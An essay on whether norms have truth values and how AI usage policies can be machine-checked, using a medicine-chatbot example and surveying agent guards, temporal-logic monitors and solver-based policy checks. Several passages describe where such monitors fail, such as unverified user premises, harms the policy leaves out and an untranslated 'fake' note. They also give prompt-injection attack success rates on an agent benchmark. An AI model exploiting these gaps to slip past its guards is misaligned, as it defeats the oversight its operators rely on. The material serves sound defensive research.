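# Norms without truth values and machine-checkable AI policies

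## Which parts of a usage policy can be true or false

A usage policy is the set of written rules on what people may use an AI system for and how the system must respond. A company that runs such a system has reason to check by machine whether the system follows the rules, because staff cannot read every response. Much of the software that might do this comes from logic, and logicians designed it for statements, meaning sentences that are true or false. Many philosophers hold that rules are not statements. "Aspirin is a painkiller" is true, but a command such as "Close the door" is neither true nor false, and the rule "Do not state a drug dose" seems much more like the command.

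Engineers can restate the policy as true-or-false statements anyway. They can treat it as a device that takes in a description of a situation and outputs obligations or a decision. Or they can leave it in ordinary words and have a language model interpret it. The drawbacks of each choice depend on which parts of a policy can be true or false.

### A health assistant with five rules

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers the public's questions about medicines, and gives it this policy:

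| Rule | Text | Condition | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Never state a dose. | none | requires ¬d |
| R2 | If you state a dose, add the warning to ask a pharmacist. | d | requires w |
| R3 | If you state no dose, leave that warning out. | ¬d | requires ¬w |
| R4 | In an emergency, state the first-aid dose. | e | requires d |
| R5 | You may state a dose to a verified clinician. | c | permits d |

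The letters stand for statements about a single response and the conversation around it: d means that the response states a dose, w that it contains the pharmacist warning, e that the user is in an emergency, and c that the user is a verified clinician. The sign ¬ means "not". In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, O(x) means "x is obligatory", so R1 becomes O(¬d).

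The policy has the kinds of faults found in real rulebooks. R1 and R4 conflict in an emergency. R5 looks like an exception to R1, though neither rule mentions the other. R2 gives an instruction for a case that R1 was supposed to rule out. R1 to R3, combined with a response that states a dose, have the same structure as a puzzle Roderick Chisholm published in 1963.

### The rule, the report and the verdict

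R1 itself is a norm, the prohibition that the company lays down. "This policy forbids stating doses" is a norm-proposition, a statement about what a given policy requires, forbids or permits. "This response keeps R1" is a compliance claim. People mix these up in conversation without much harm, but a program that does so produces nonsense.

They differ in what would show them to be mistaken. Somebody can check the norm-proposition against the policy document and the compliance claim against the response, but there is nothing to check R1 itself against. A doctor may think R1 foolish, and the company may repeal it, but neither shows that it is false. A response that states a dose breaks R1 without refuting it, whereas a black swan refutes "All swans are white".

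The two statements also vary independently. If the company deletes R1 at noon, "This policy forbids stating doses" becomes false, but it remains true that the assistant's eleven o'clock response broke the rule then in force. While R1 is in force, the norm-proposition stays true however often the assistant breaks the rule.

Narváez Mora's *Norms as functions* uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list to explain why. A man shops from a list, and a spy follows him and lists what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the spy's list, the spy should correct the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper should correct the basket. R1 is like the shopper's list, and an auditor's report is like the spy's. In Narváez Mora's terms, an order makes an act correct or incorrect, and the act makes a description true or false. So R1 makes the response "Take two tablets every six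 hours" incorrect, and that response makes the sentence "The response states no dose" false.

The grammar of a sentence does not show whether it states a norm or reports one. In *Norms Language and Truth*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) gives the example of a man who says "You may park your car in front of my house." He may be giving permission, which is neither true nor false, or he may be informing a visitor about the parking regulations, in which case he could be wrong. Similarly, R5 grants a permission when it appears in the policy, but a support engineer who repeats it word for word to a customer is reporting that permission, and she could be wrong if the policy has changed since she last read it. Plain indicative sentences can also state norms. Von Wright cites the line in the Finnish constitution that the president assumes office on 1 March after the election,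 which prescribes what the president ought to do rather than describing a habit. A policy author who writes "The assistant does not state doses" is probably also stating a norm, but anyone who translates policy text into logic based on the mood of the verb will classify that line as a statement of fact.

Von Wright thought the no-truth thesis was safe for prescriptions, which are the commands and permissions that an authority gives to a subject. He was only inclined to accept it for the rules of games, and he left moral norms out of the discussion. A usage policy is a very clear case of a prescription, so it is among the norms for which the thesis is most secure.

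### What logicians mean by "follows"

The missing truth value matters because logic relies on truth for nearly everything. Hage's *Norms as functions and as individuals* gives the standard definition of validity: an argument is valid if every logically possible world that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. A "world" here can be just an assignment of true or false to each letter, so the four letters d, w, e and c give sixteen worlds. The conclusion of a valid argument is a logical consequence of its premises. A set of statements is consistent if at least one world makes all of them true.

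"If a then x" gets a definition of the same kind. Logicians write it a → x, call it material implication, and count it false in one case only, where a holds and x fails. For the "if" in R2 the possibilities are these:

| States a dose (d) | Adds the warning (w) | d → w |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | false |
| no | yes | true |
| no | no | true |

This matches the compliance claim for R2 rather well, since a response breaks R2 exactly when it states a dose and omits the warning. But in the last two rows the response states no dose, which makes d → w true whatever else the response contains. A checker that runs over a thousand such responses will report a thousand passes for R2, even though R2 applied to none of them.

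The definition of validity also means that any conclusion follows from the premises d and ¬d. No world makes both premises true, so no world makes them both true and the conclusion false. The same result can be derived step by step. The premise d implies "d or the moon is made of cheese", which is true if either half is. Since ¬d rules out the first half, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Logicians call this explosion, and it is why an inconsistent set of statements is useless as a basis for inference.

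A programmer can introduce a contradiction by accident. Suppose they enter R1 into a theorem prover as the bare statement ¬d, and then enter the fact that this morning's response stated a dose, d. From this contradiction the prover can derive any statement, including that the response contains the warning, that it does not, and that the user is a verified clinician. The prover is working correctly, but the programmer entered a prohibition as if it described what the assistant does.

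### Jørgensen's dilemma

If logicians define validity through truth, and rules have no truth value, then no rule can be the premise or the conclusion of a valid argument. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out to start a discussion of this in a short paper in the journal *Erkenntnis*. Jørgensen (1938), in *Imperatives and logic*, dealt with sentences whose main verb is in the imperative mood, and he included requests and pleas along with orders. His trouble was that some inferences between imperatives look as good as any others. Hilpinen (2006), in *Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions*, quotes one of his examples:

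> Love your neighbor as yourself!
> Love yourself!
> Therefore: Love your neighbor!

The health assistant provides a more ordinary example: "Never state a dose. 'Take two tablets every six hours' states a dose. Therefore, do not write 'Take two tablets every six hours'." Someone who accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion would seem not to have understood them. Yet the first and third sentences are neither true nor false, so the argument cannot be valid as logicians define validity. Either such inferences are invalid, or the definition is wrong. Alf Ross named this problem "Jørgensen's dilemma" in 1941.

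Hage objects that people wrongly trace the problem to Jørgensen, who wrote about orders and not about general rules such as "Car drivers must carry a licence". The objection is historically fair, but the distinction does not solve the problem for usage policies, since Hage agrees that general rules also lack truth values.

The lack of truth values causes problems beyond inference. *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Hansen, 2008) points out that expressions without truth values cannot be consistent or contradictory in the usual sense, and that "and", "or" and "not" cannot apply to them in the usual way. So a policy author cannot use the textbook definition of contradiction to decide whether R1 contradicts R4.

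"Not" is especially awkward to apply to norms. Von Wright's *Deontic Logic*, a later chapter of the same 1963 book, considers what the negation of an order to open a window could be: an order to leave it closed, a permission to leave it closed, or a report that nobody has given such an order. Similarly, "not R1" might be an instruction to state a dose, a permission to state one, or the information that no rule forbids it. The last of these is a norm-proposition, not a norm. Von Wright chose the permission because he wanted each norm to have exactly one negation and wanted negating a norm twice to give back the original. His choice is reasonable, but negating "It is raining" requires no such choice.

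### Ways out, and where they lead

Hilpinen finds two suggestions in Jørgensen's paper. One is to define validity through some other property that behaves like truth. In 1939, Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed satisfaction. An imperative is satisfied if what it commands is the case. This handles the tablets example, since a response that contains a dose can't satisfy "Never state a dose". But it also allows inferences it shouldn't. "Add the pharmacist warning or publish the user's medical history" would follow from "Add the pharmacist warning", because anyone who adds the warning satisfies both commands. Ross noticed this oddity and suggested using the property of being in force, so that one directive follows from another if it is in force whenever the other is. He left open how to understand "in force".

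The other suggestion, which Walter Dubislav proposed in 1937 and Jørgensen preferred, is indirect. It pairs each directive with a statement, and directives then have the same logical relations to each other as their paired statements. The results depend on which statement is chosen for each directive, and Jørgensen described two methods for choosing it.

He could remove the command and keep a description of what is commanded. "Close the door" becomes "The door-closer closes the door", and R1 becomes "The assistant states no dose". Or he could take "Such an action is to be performed" as short for "There is a person who is commanding that the action is to be performed", which observation can confirm or refute. R1 then becomes "The company is commanding the assistant to state no dose".

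Those partners are roughly the compliance claim and the norm-proposition, and they give different results when a policy has a fault. In an emergency, for example, R1 and R4 both apply. Under the stripping method, their partners are "The assistant states no dose" and "The assistant states a dose", which contradict each other, so any statement at all follows from them. Under the reporting method, the partners are "The company commands that the assistant state no dose" and "The company commands that it state one". Both may well be true, since companies do write policies like that, and arbitrary statements don't follow from them.

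Most deontic logicians treat normative sentences as reports of norms, and *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) calls this the mainstream approach. The distinction between norms and reports of them is older than the term "norm-proposition". In a 1941 book, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius separated "genuine" legal sentences, which lay down the law, from "spurious" ones, which state what the law is. Von Wright credits him as the first to see clearly that the same words can be used for either purpose, and adds an account of what makes the reports true. The truth-ground of "You may park here", said as information, is the existence of a regulation that permits it. Why the regulation exists is a separate question, whose answer concerns the aims of whoever made it.

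The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin thought we cannot infer the logic of rules from the logic of reports about them, and called the assumption that we can a "pre-established harmony". Their counterexample, as Hilpinen reports it, is the principle that if a system makes something obligatory, it does not also make the opposite obligatory. Someone might hold that principle for norms, but it is plainly false as a claim about what systems of norms contain, since a legislator can issue incompatible norms. They therefore kept the logic of norms and the logic of norm-propositions as separate systems, and Åqvist (2008) worked on axioms for each in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*. Von Wright was less sure, and admitted in *Deontic Logic* that he did not know whether his own system was best understood as a theory of norms or of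 statements about them.

In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) complain that the usual formal systems treat norms as if they could be true or false, and routinely apply "and", "or" and "most spectacularly *not*" to them. Their own system stores a norm as a pair of condition and requirement, with no truth value.

### The case that norms are true after all

A minority, including Hilpinen, reject the premise. Hilpinen argues that Jørgensen looked for the wrong content. The content of "Risto, close the door!" is that Risto is required to close the door, not that he closes it, and a statement of what is required can be true. A speaker with the standing to give the order makes it true by saying it. A bystander who later reports that Risto must close the door expresses the same proposition, and is right or wrong depending on whether it fits the norms already laid down.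 On this view, R1 and "Doses are forbidden" have the same content, and a rule follows from other rules in the ordinary way, without a second logic.

*Lógica deóntica y verdad* (2006) calls the dilemma a pseudoproblem because a semantics for deontic logic needs only some admissible interpretation that assigns truth values to norms, and the standard semantics provides one. It also criticises an attempt by Alchourrón and Antonio Martino to do without truth by taking "follows from" as primitive and giving rules for the use of "obligatory". The article objects that they never supplied genuine rules for introducing "obligatory".

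Each view has something to explain. Those who deny that norms are true must explain why the inference about the tablets is a good one, and how rules work inside larger sentences. Someone who says "If the assistant must not state doses, the reply templates need rewriting" forbids nothing, yet that sentence and R1 together imply that the templates need rewriting. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, and *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses it together with Jørgensen's dilemma. For a written policy, a fairly easy reply is to read the if-clause as a norm-proposition about that policy. This reply is much harder to defend for morality, where there is no document to consult.

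Reading rules as reports creates a problem, which Hage makes explicit. "The rule that car drivers must carry a licence is valid" and "Carol drives a car" can each be true or false, but in classical logic nothing about Carol's duties follows from them, because the first is about a rule and the second is about Carol. Hage connects them by adding a constraint to the logic. In any possible world where a rule is valid and its conditions hold, its conclusion must also be true. A checker that works from norm-propositions needs a similar link between rules and their conclusions, which its designers may add without noticing.

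Anyone who says that norms can be true must explain what makes them true without counting too many norms as true. Daniel Mendonca tried to give norms special values in a three-valued logic. Ratti (2013), in *Lógica de tres valores y dilema de Jørgensen*, objects that the resulting tables validate inferences from what is the case to what ought to be, and vice versa. A checker that used those tables could conclude that the assistant should state doses from the fact that it does. Hilpinen's account avoids this by tying a norm's truth to an act of issuing it, but the issuer must have the authority to do so. An intern who types R1 into the policy without authority does not make it true. If the company validly issued both R1 and R4, then in an emergency it is true that stating a dose is forbidden and also true that it is required. A defender of the account must either accept both truths or explain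 why one of the rules did not take effect.

Narváez Mora tries to explain norms without any notion of truth by treating a norm as a function that maps kinds of action to "correct" or "incorrect", since functions are neither true nor false. Meier (2025), in *Reconstructing norms as functions*, rebuilt the proposal in set theory and concluded that it still needs a notion of truth.

The dispute over whether norms can be true or false matters less for a policy with a known author and a fixed text than it does in ethics. Hilpinen treats norms as true relative to a code, while his opponents apply truth and falsity to norm-propositions, which state what a code contains. On either account, a program can look up whether this policy forbids giving doses, and a response that violates the prohibition doesn't make it false.

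### What should a checker compute?

Hage notes that rules both guide future behaviour and serve to evaluate past behaviour. An assistant needs to know what the policy demands before it responds, and an auditor uses the policy to find which logged responses broke which rules. The research note *Norms and truth values* is concerned with evaluation when it describes a specification for company law as assigning truth values to sequences of events without having a truth value itself. Similarly, one can think of R1 as a test that a response passes or fails.

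Suppose a member of the public writes in an emergency, and the assistant states the first-aid dose but omits the pharmacist warning. Then e and d are true, and c and w are false. The response breaks R1 and R2 but complies with R4. It also complies with R3, but only because R3's condition wasn't met. R5 is a permission, so it can't be broken.

A checker that returns only "non-compliant" is correct, but it would return the same result if the assistant had stayed silent, because silence breaks R4. A checker that returns the obligations in force would list "state no dose", "state the dose" and "add the warning". That list describes the policy accurately but doesn't help an assistant that has to respond. A checker that must release or block the response has to rank R1 against R4, and the five rules don't rank them. Should the program compute whether a response keeps each rule, what the policy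 requires in the situation, or what should happen next? And what should it return when the policy doesn't determine an answer?

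## The case for writing a policy as true-or-false statements

The company made the rules when it adopted the policy. The checker only reports on them, for example that the policy forbids stating doses, that a response states one, and that the response therefore breaks R1. These norm-propositions and compliance claims have truth values, so someone who is convinced that norms have none can still build the whole checker in classical logic.

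The practical reason to write a policy as true-or-false statements is that existing software can check it. Mature programs can take a set of statements and either prove that a conclusion follows or return a counterexample, a concrete case in which the statements are true and the conclusion is false. Before release, a policy team could use such a program to check whether any response can satisfy all the rules, and an auditor who doubts a verdict could rerun the proof. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual alternative, in which developers encode each policy anew in ordinary code for each application, and other people find that code hard to audit or reuse.

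A designer still has to decide what the statements should be about. Designers have written policies as statements about acceptable worlds, about responses and logs, and about who is entitled to what.

### Obligation as truth in every acceptable world

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Deontic Logic* calls standard deontic logic the most cited and studied system in the field. This system adds the operator O to propositional logic and gives O(x), "x is obligatory", a truth condition. For any world w, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in w holds in them. O(x) is true in w if x holds in every acceptable world, and P(x), "x is permitted", is true in w if x holds in at least one.

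With only the letters d and w, there are four worlds. R1 and R3 make only one of them acceptable, the world with no dose and no warning, so O(¬d) and O(¬w) are both true. Suppose the assistant states a dose anyway. The actual world is then unacceptable, but O(¬d) is still true in it because its truth depends on what happens in the acceptable world. So d and O(¬d) can both be true, without the contradiction that a bare ¬d caused.

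The system keeps all the theorems of propositional logic and adds three principles:

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | O(x → y) → (O(x) → O(y)) | If a conditional is obligatory and so is its if-part, then so is its then-part. |
| D | O(x) → ¬O(¬x) | If something is obligatory, its opposite is not. |
| Necessitation | if x is a theorem, so is O(x) | Logical truths are obligatory. |

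The logic of obligation has no axiom O(x) → x ("if x is obligatory, then x is true"), because people break obligations. The logic of necessity usually has a similar axiom, since whatever is necessarily true is true.

Most of the useful inferences rely on K. If R1 is O(¬d) and R3 is O(¬d → ¬w), then K gives O(¬w), which means the assistant must leave the warning out. This is an ordinary deduction because the rules are written as true-or-false statements, whereas Jørgensen could not count the same inference between commands as valid.

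D holds because the system requires every standpoint to have at least one acceptable world. If O(x) and O(¬x) were both true, x and ¬x would both hold in that world, which is impossible. The drawback is that the system can't describe a policy that requires both x and ¬x, as R1 and R4 together do in an emergency.

Necessitation looks odd because it makes it obligatory that the assistant either states a dose or doesn't. According to the Stanford entry, few people have defended the rule on its merits, and logicians keep it mostly because it places the system in a well-understood family. Gabriel Uzquiano's *Deontic Logic* suggests a harmless reading, in which O(x) means that x follows from what a system of norms requires. Logical truths then qualify automatically, because they follow from anything. The same reading makes Ross's inference, which reappears here as the theorem O(x) → O(x or y),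 less troubling. Once the assistant has stated a dose, "Add the warning or publish the user's medical history" does follow from what R2 requires, though nobody would want a checker to list it as a duty.

That reading also turns O(x) into a norm-proposition, which a checker needs. But it makes D harder to defend, because Alchourrón and Bulygin's objection then applies directly.

### The policy as a formula about the response

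To find out whether a particular response complied, Jørgensen's simpler stripping method is enough. With ∧ for "and", R1 to R3 become one formula:

¬d ∧ (d → w) ∧ (¬d → ¬w)

Here it is for two responses to a question about ibuprofen:

| Response | d | w | R1: ¬d | R2: d → w | R3: ¬d → ¬w | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen reduces pain and swelling." | false | false | true | true | true | **true** |
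| "Take two tablets every six hours." | true | false | false | false | true | **false** |

A response that states a dose makes the formula false, but it doesn't create a contradiction, because the formula is not a premise here. A sensible checker would also report the three parts separately, because a response that states a dose and adds the warning still makes the whole formula false, and the company will want to know that the response followed R2.

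Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QUADSENTINEL*, built a guard of this kind for teams of AI agents, which act through software tools and send each other messages. Before deployment, a language model translates the written policy into predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the current step, and formulas that combine them. The rule against publishing sensitive information becomes ¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content). If an agent tries to post a secret access key to a public site, both predicates are true, so the formula is false and the guard blocks the post. The guard also outputs a witness, the smallest set of facts that breaks the rule, so an engineer can see what went wrong.

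One language model decides which predicates in the formulas are true. To save time, it re-evaluates only those that look relevant to the current step or that the rules for the tool in use depend on. Another model, the referee, makes the final decision and can overrule the logic. In one of the paper's examples, an agent searches the web for information on dark-net markets. The guard marks the step as engaging in an illegal activity because of its keywords, which makes the rule against illegal activity false. The referee allows the search anyway, on the grounds that looking up a market is different from trading on it.

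That was the right decision, but it means the guard's verdict is not the truth value of a formula. The referee, a stronger model that reviews the first model's refusals, also greatly affects the results. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, the full system with OpenAI's GPT-4o models blocked 85.2% of the unsafe cases and 2.3% of the safe ones. When Yang and colleagues removed this review, the guard blocked every unsafe case and 34.1% of the safe ones.

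A human can fix some of these mistakes by rewording the policy. In another example, the guard wrongly classed a temporary log file as critical to the system, and the remedy was to replace the vague predicate "critical to system operation" with a test on the file's location. Rewording a predicate doesn't help when the policy omits a harm. If an agent creates thousands of empty files to exhaust a machine, the compliance claim "this action breaks no rule" is true under the paper's example policy.

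### Formulas about a whole conversation

Some rules concern more than one response. Suppose the company decides that R5 is an exception to R1 and wants to allow doses only after the assistant has verified the user as a clinician. Checking whether a response follows that rule requires the log as well as the response itself.

A formula of linear temporal logic is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of events, each marked with the letters that hold at that point. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) give the standard operators in *NeuroNL2LTL*. X x means that x holds at the next event, G x that it holds at every event from now on, F x that it holds at some event now or later, and x U y that x holds until y does. For a whole conversation, R1 is G ¬d, and G(d → F w) requires every dose to be accompanied or followed by a warning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that temporal logic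 has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do.

These traces are infinite, and a program that watches a live conversation has seen only the beginning of one. It therefore needs a third verdict. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, describes the usual monitors, which after each event output true, false or inconclusive, depending on whether the events so far settle the matter. Consider a conversation in which the assistant first gives general information, then states a dose without a warning, then adds the warning in a separate message:

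| Formula | After the information | After the dose | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬d (never a dose) | inconclusive | false | false |
| F w (a warning at some point) | inconclusive | inconclusive | true |
| G(d → F w) (every dose gets a warning) | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |

An assistant that has gone a year without stating a dose still gets "inconclusive" on the first formula, because it might state one tomorrow. The last formula never gets a definite verdict, because the assistant might still give a missing warning, or might state a later dose without ever giving one.

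The formula is true or false of the complete trace even when the monitor has too little of the trace to determine which, so an "inconclusive" verdict doesn't mean that the rule lacks a truth value. Fischer's proposal replaces the endless "inconclusive" with a prediction and a confidence score, and guarantees that the prediction is eventually correct. A policy author can use a simpler remedy and set a deadline. If the warning must appear in the same response as the dose, the rule is G(d → w), and the monitor can output "false" as soon as a response contains a dose without the warning.

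A monitor's verdict can also be uncertain about what has already happened, because a person or a program has to judge whether a message contained a dose. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, 2026) uses four verdicts instead of three, so that a component whose output is only a guess can't produce a definite refusal.

A guard must release or block an action without knowing what will happen next, so its rules refer to past events. Those events are settled, so a formula about them is already true or false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that applies such formulas to conversations with a language model. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), an agent that repairs computer systems could take a destructive step only with a recent approval on record, and the monitor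 blocked the step when the approval was missing and when it was out of date. Simple past-time logic can't express every rule, because it has no way to count. A limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling period, for example, needs counting, as the *SoK* survey points out.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, took the idea furthest. They wrote policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs, and placed a guard between an agent and its tools. The rules use three backward-looking operators. PREVIOUS means that something held at the last relevant event, ONCE that it held at some earlier event, and SINCE that a condition has held continuously from some earlier event. The company's dose rule would be d → ONCE(c). The guard allows a call to a tool exactly when

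(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no data is missing or malformed).

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's answer matches the policy's meaning in temporal logic for every possible history. So if the guard allows a call, the call satisfies the formal policy. They state that this protects the company only if the guard's data match the real state of the database, every call that matters passes through the guard, and the reviewed policy is the right one.

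Their tests show how much depends on the last condition. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents executed at least 33 tool calls that the formal policy forbids, while guarded agents executed none. Task success did not change significantly when the guard explained its refusals. The team also had a language model judge the same conversations against the original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those in which the guard explained its refusals. The judge makes mistakes, but some violations were likely to remain because the team had formalised only the parts of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

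A formal policy can also be far too strict. On DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to slip instructions to the agent, the team let the agent read data but not change it. Direct attacks then succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, a loss the team could not have predicted from any theorem about the guard.

### The policy as axioms for a solver

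An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas, including formulas about numbers and other data types, can all be true together. An engineer can also use it to prove that a claim C follows from rules M and premises P, by checking whether M, P and ¬C can all be true together. If no assignment of values makes them all true, C is a logical consequence of M and P, and any assignment that does is a counterexample. The method works on fairly large rulebooks. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied it to 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, with 85 variables for things like alarms and flow limits.

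Here the policy is among the premises, whereas in the ibuprofen example it was the formula under test. That is reasonable for a staff handbook that sets out who gets parental leave, because an employee can't make the handbook's account of eligibility false by misbehaving. But entering R1 as the premise ¬d would repeat the programmer's mistake with the theorem prover. The company would have to enter a norm-proposition instead, with a variable such as "doseAllowed" that stays false whatever the assistant does.

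Amazon sells the best-known service of this kind. Automated Reasoning checks became generally available in August 2025, as its cloud division announced in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* and a paper by the team behind the service, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

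1. A company uploads a document, such as its staff handbook.
2. A language model goes through the text in pieces and extracts rules and variables. Each variable has a type and a description in plain words. The parental-leave rule comes out as `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`. The notation puts each operator first, so this reads: if the employee is full-time and has worked more than 12 months, the employee is eligible.
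3. Staff review the result. The service links each rule to the sentences it came from, flags rules that contradict each other, and runs test questions.
4. Once the chatbot is live, several language models independently translate each question and answer into premises and claims. In the documentation's example, a full-time employee of 18 months asks about parental leave and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.
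5. The solver tests the claim against the rules and premises.

In this case the solver searches for a way to make the claim false. The employee is full-time and 18 is more than 12, so the rule makes the employee eligible, and the solver finds no such way and returns VALID.

There are seven possible results. The table follows the definitions in An and colleagues' paper and AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. Its first three cases apply the single leave rule above.

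| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim must be true, given the rules and premises. | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible." |
| INVALID | The claim must be false, given the rules and premises. | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible." |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false. | 18 months, hours not mentioned: "You are eligible." |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules contradict each other. | "I'm full-time and also part-time." |
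| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagree too much to go on. | "Can they take leave?", with no hint of who "they" are |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input is too large or complicated to process. | A reply with hundreds of connected claims |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text has no counterpart among the policy's variables. | "What's the weather like today?" |

SATISFIABLE is easy to underrate. Suppose an employee of three months asks about leave and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. AWS's guide to test results gives almost this case as an example of INVALID, under the rule that employees with a year's service get leave. Read strictly as an implication, though, that rule leaves open whether people with less service get leave, so the solver would return SATISFIABLE. To get INVALID, the policy writer must add that nobody else is eligible, which human readers assume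 without noticing.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* says that policies describe "what is true, not how to compute it". Policy writers should avoid procedures ("first check whether the employee is full-time") and priorities between rules, because in logic all the rules apply at once. A writer who wants probation to block leave has to add "and not on probation" to the leave rule itself. The guide also warns against bare assertions. A line containing only `eligibleForParentalLeave` makes everyone eligible by definition, so the check returns IMPOSSIBLE for an input that mentions someone ineligible. Amazon in effect asks its customers to turn norms into norm-propositions before the solver processes them.

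The service checks only whether an answer about the policy is correct. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it returns findings and blocks nothing, so the customer's own software must decide whether to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the user a question.

An and colleagues give an example where the solver is useful. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half the price in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of credit and come in blocks of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor finally spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

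The obvious calculation supports the chatbot's answer, but the solver found a way to pay less. In the obvious calculation, the discount reduces the $37.50 price to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. In the solver's alternative, the price with the smaller discount and the fee is about $38.13. The visitor covers $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pays the rest in cash, for a total of about $35.34 after tax. The verdict was SATISFIABLE, with both calculations attached. Two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had judged the chatbot's answer to be correct.

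### What a VALID result proves

A VALID result means that the translated claims are true under every assignment of values to the policy's variables that makes the extracted rules and translated premises true. Given those rules and translations, the result is as certain as a mathematical proof, and a third party can rederive it with a theorem prover.

The proof is about formulas, so it applies to the handbook and the conversation only if the formulas match them. Language models write the rules and the translations, and AWS tells customers who trust their rules to check the translation when a result is wrong. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". In An and colleagues' main test, which used rules that no human had corrected, the service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions. It also withheld approval from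 962 of the 1,131 valid answers.

The check is also limited to what the policy's variables represent. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the result may be VALID. The service will probably list the word "fake" among the parts it couldn't translate, but a developer who reads only the verdict will miss it.

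The solver also doesn't check whether the premises are true. If an employee who has worked for three months types "18 months", the solver returns a correct proof based on the false figure. Sankar and colleagues' guard avoids this by taking its facts from the company's records and treating the agent's assertions as unproven. A chatbot that answers the public often has no such records. The health assistant, for example, may have only the user's word for c (whether the user is a clinician) and e (whether there is an emergency).

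## The case for writing a policy as a generator of obligations

Before the company can use a solver, someone has to restate each rule as something that can be true, such as "doses are not allowed". Makinson and van der Torre (2000), in *Input/Output Logics*, proposed keeping the rules as they are. In their system, a policy takes the facts of a situation as input and returns the obligations for that situation. Logic operates on the facts and the results, which are all ordinary statements, but never on the rules.

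Makinson and van der Torre were reacting to deontic logicians' habit of applying "and", "or" and "not" to norms as if norms had truth values. A defender of standard deontic logic can answer that O(x) only reports what a policy requires, and that there is nothing odd about negating a report. That deals with the complaint about "not", but as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) point out in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, the logic then represents only the obligations, not the norms that produced them. A company that finds an unwelcome obligation in its results needs to know which rule to change.

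### Norms as pairs

Makinson and van der Torre write a norm as an ordered pair (a, x). The statement a, which they call the body, describes a condition, and the head x describes what the norm requires under that condition. The first four rules of the health assistant look like this:

| Rule | Pair | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | (⊤, ¬d) | In any case, state no dose. |
| R2 | (d, w) | Given a dose, add the warning. |
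| R3 | (¬d, ¬w) | Given no dose, leave the warning out. |
| R4 | (e, d) | Given an emergency, state the dose. |

The sign ⊤ stands for a logical truth, so R1 applies whatever the facts are. R5 grants a permission, and permissions go into a separate set with its own definitions.

The letters inside a pair are ordinary statements, but the pair itself is not a formula. Since "not" attaches only to formulas, ¬(d, w) can't be written, and von Wright's puzzle about what "not R1" might mean doesn't arise. A pair also can't be true by default. The implication d → w is true of every response without a dose, whereas the pair (d, w) produces no obligation for those responses, so a checker can report that R2 did not apply.

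Makinson and van der Torre call the set of pairs a transformation device and describe logic as its "secretarial assistant". Logic prepares information before it reaches the norms and unpacks what comes out, but it does not determine what the norms are.

Some rules are about other rules, and these are harder to express when norms are kept out of formulas. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) also starts from conditional norms that a designer writes down and treats material implication as inadequate for them. But its language lets one norm appear inside another, so it can express "if drinking is forbidden, smoking must be forbidden". The body of a Makinson and van der Torre pair has to be an ordinary statement, so to write "if the assistant must not state doses, rewrite the reply templates", a policy team would need a new letter for "the policy forbids stating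 doses" and would have to keep it up to date when the policy changed.

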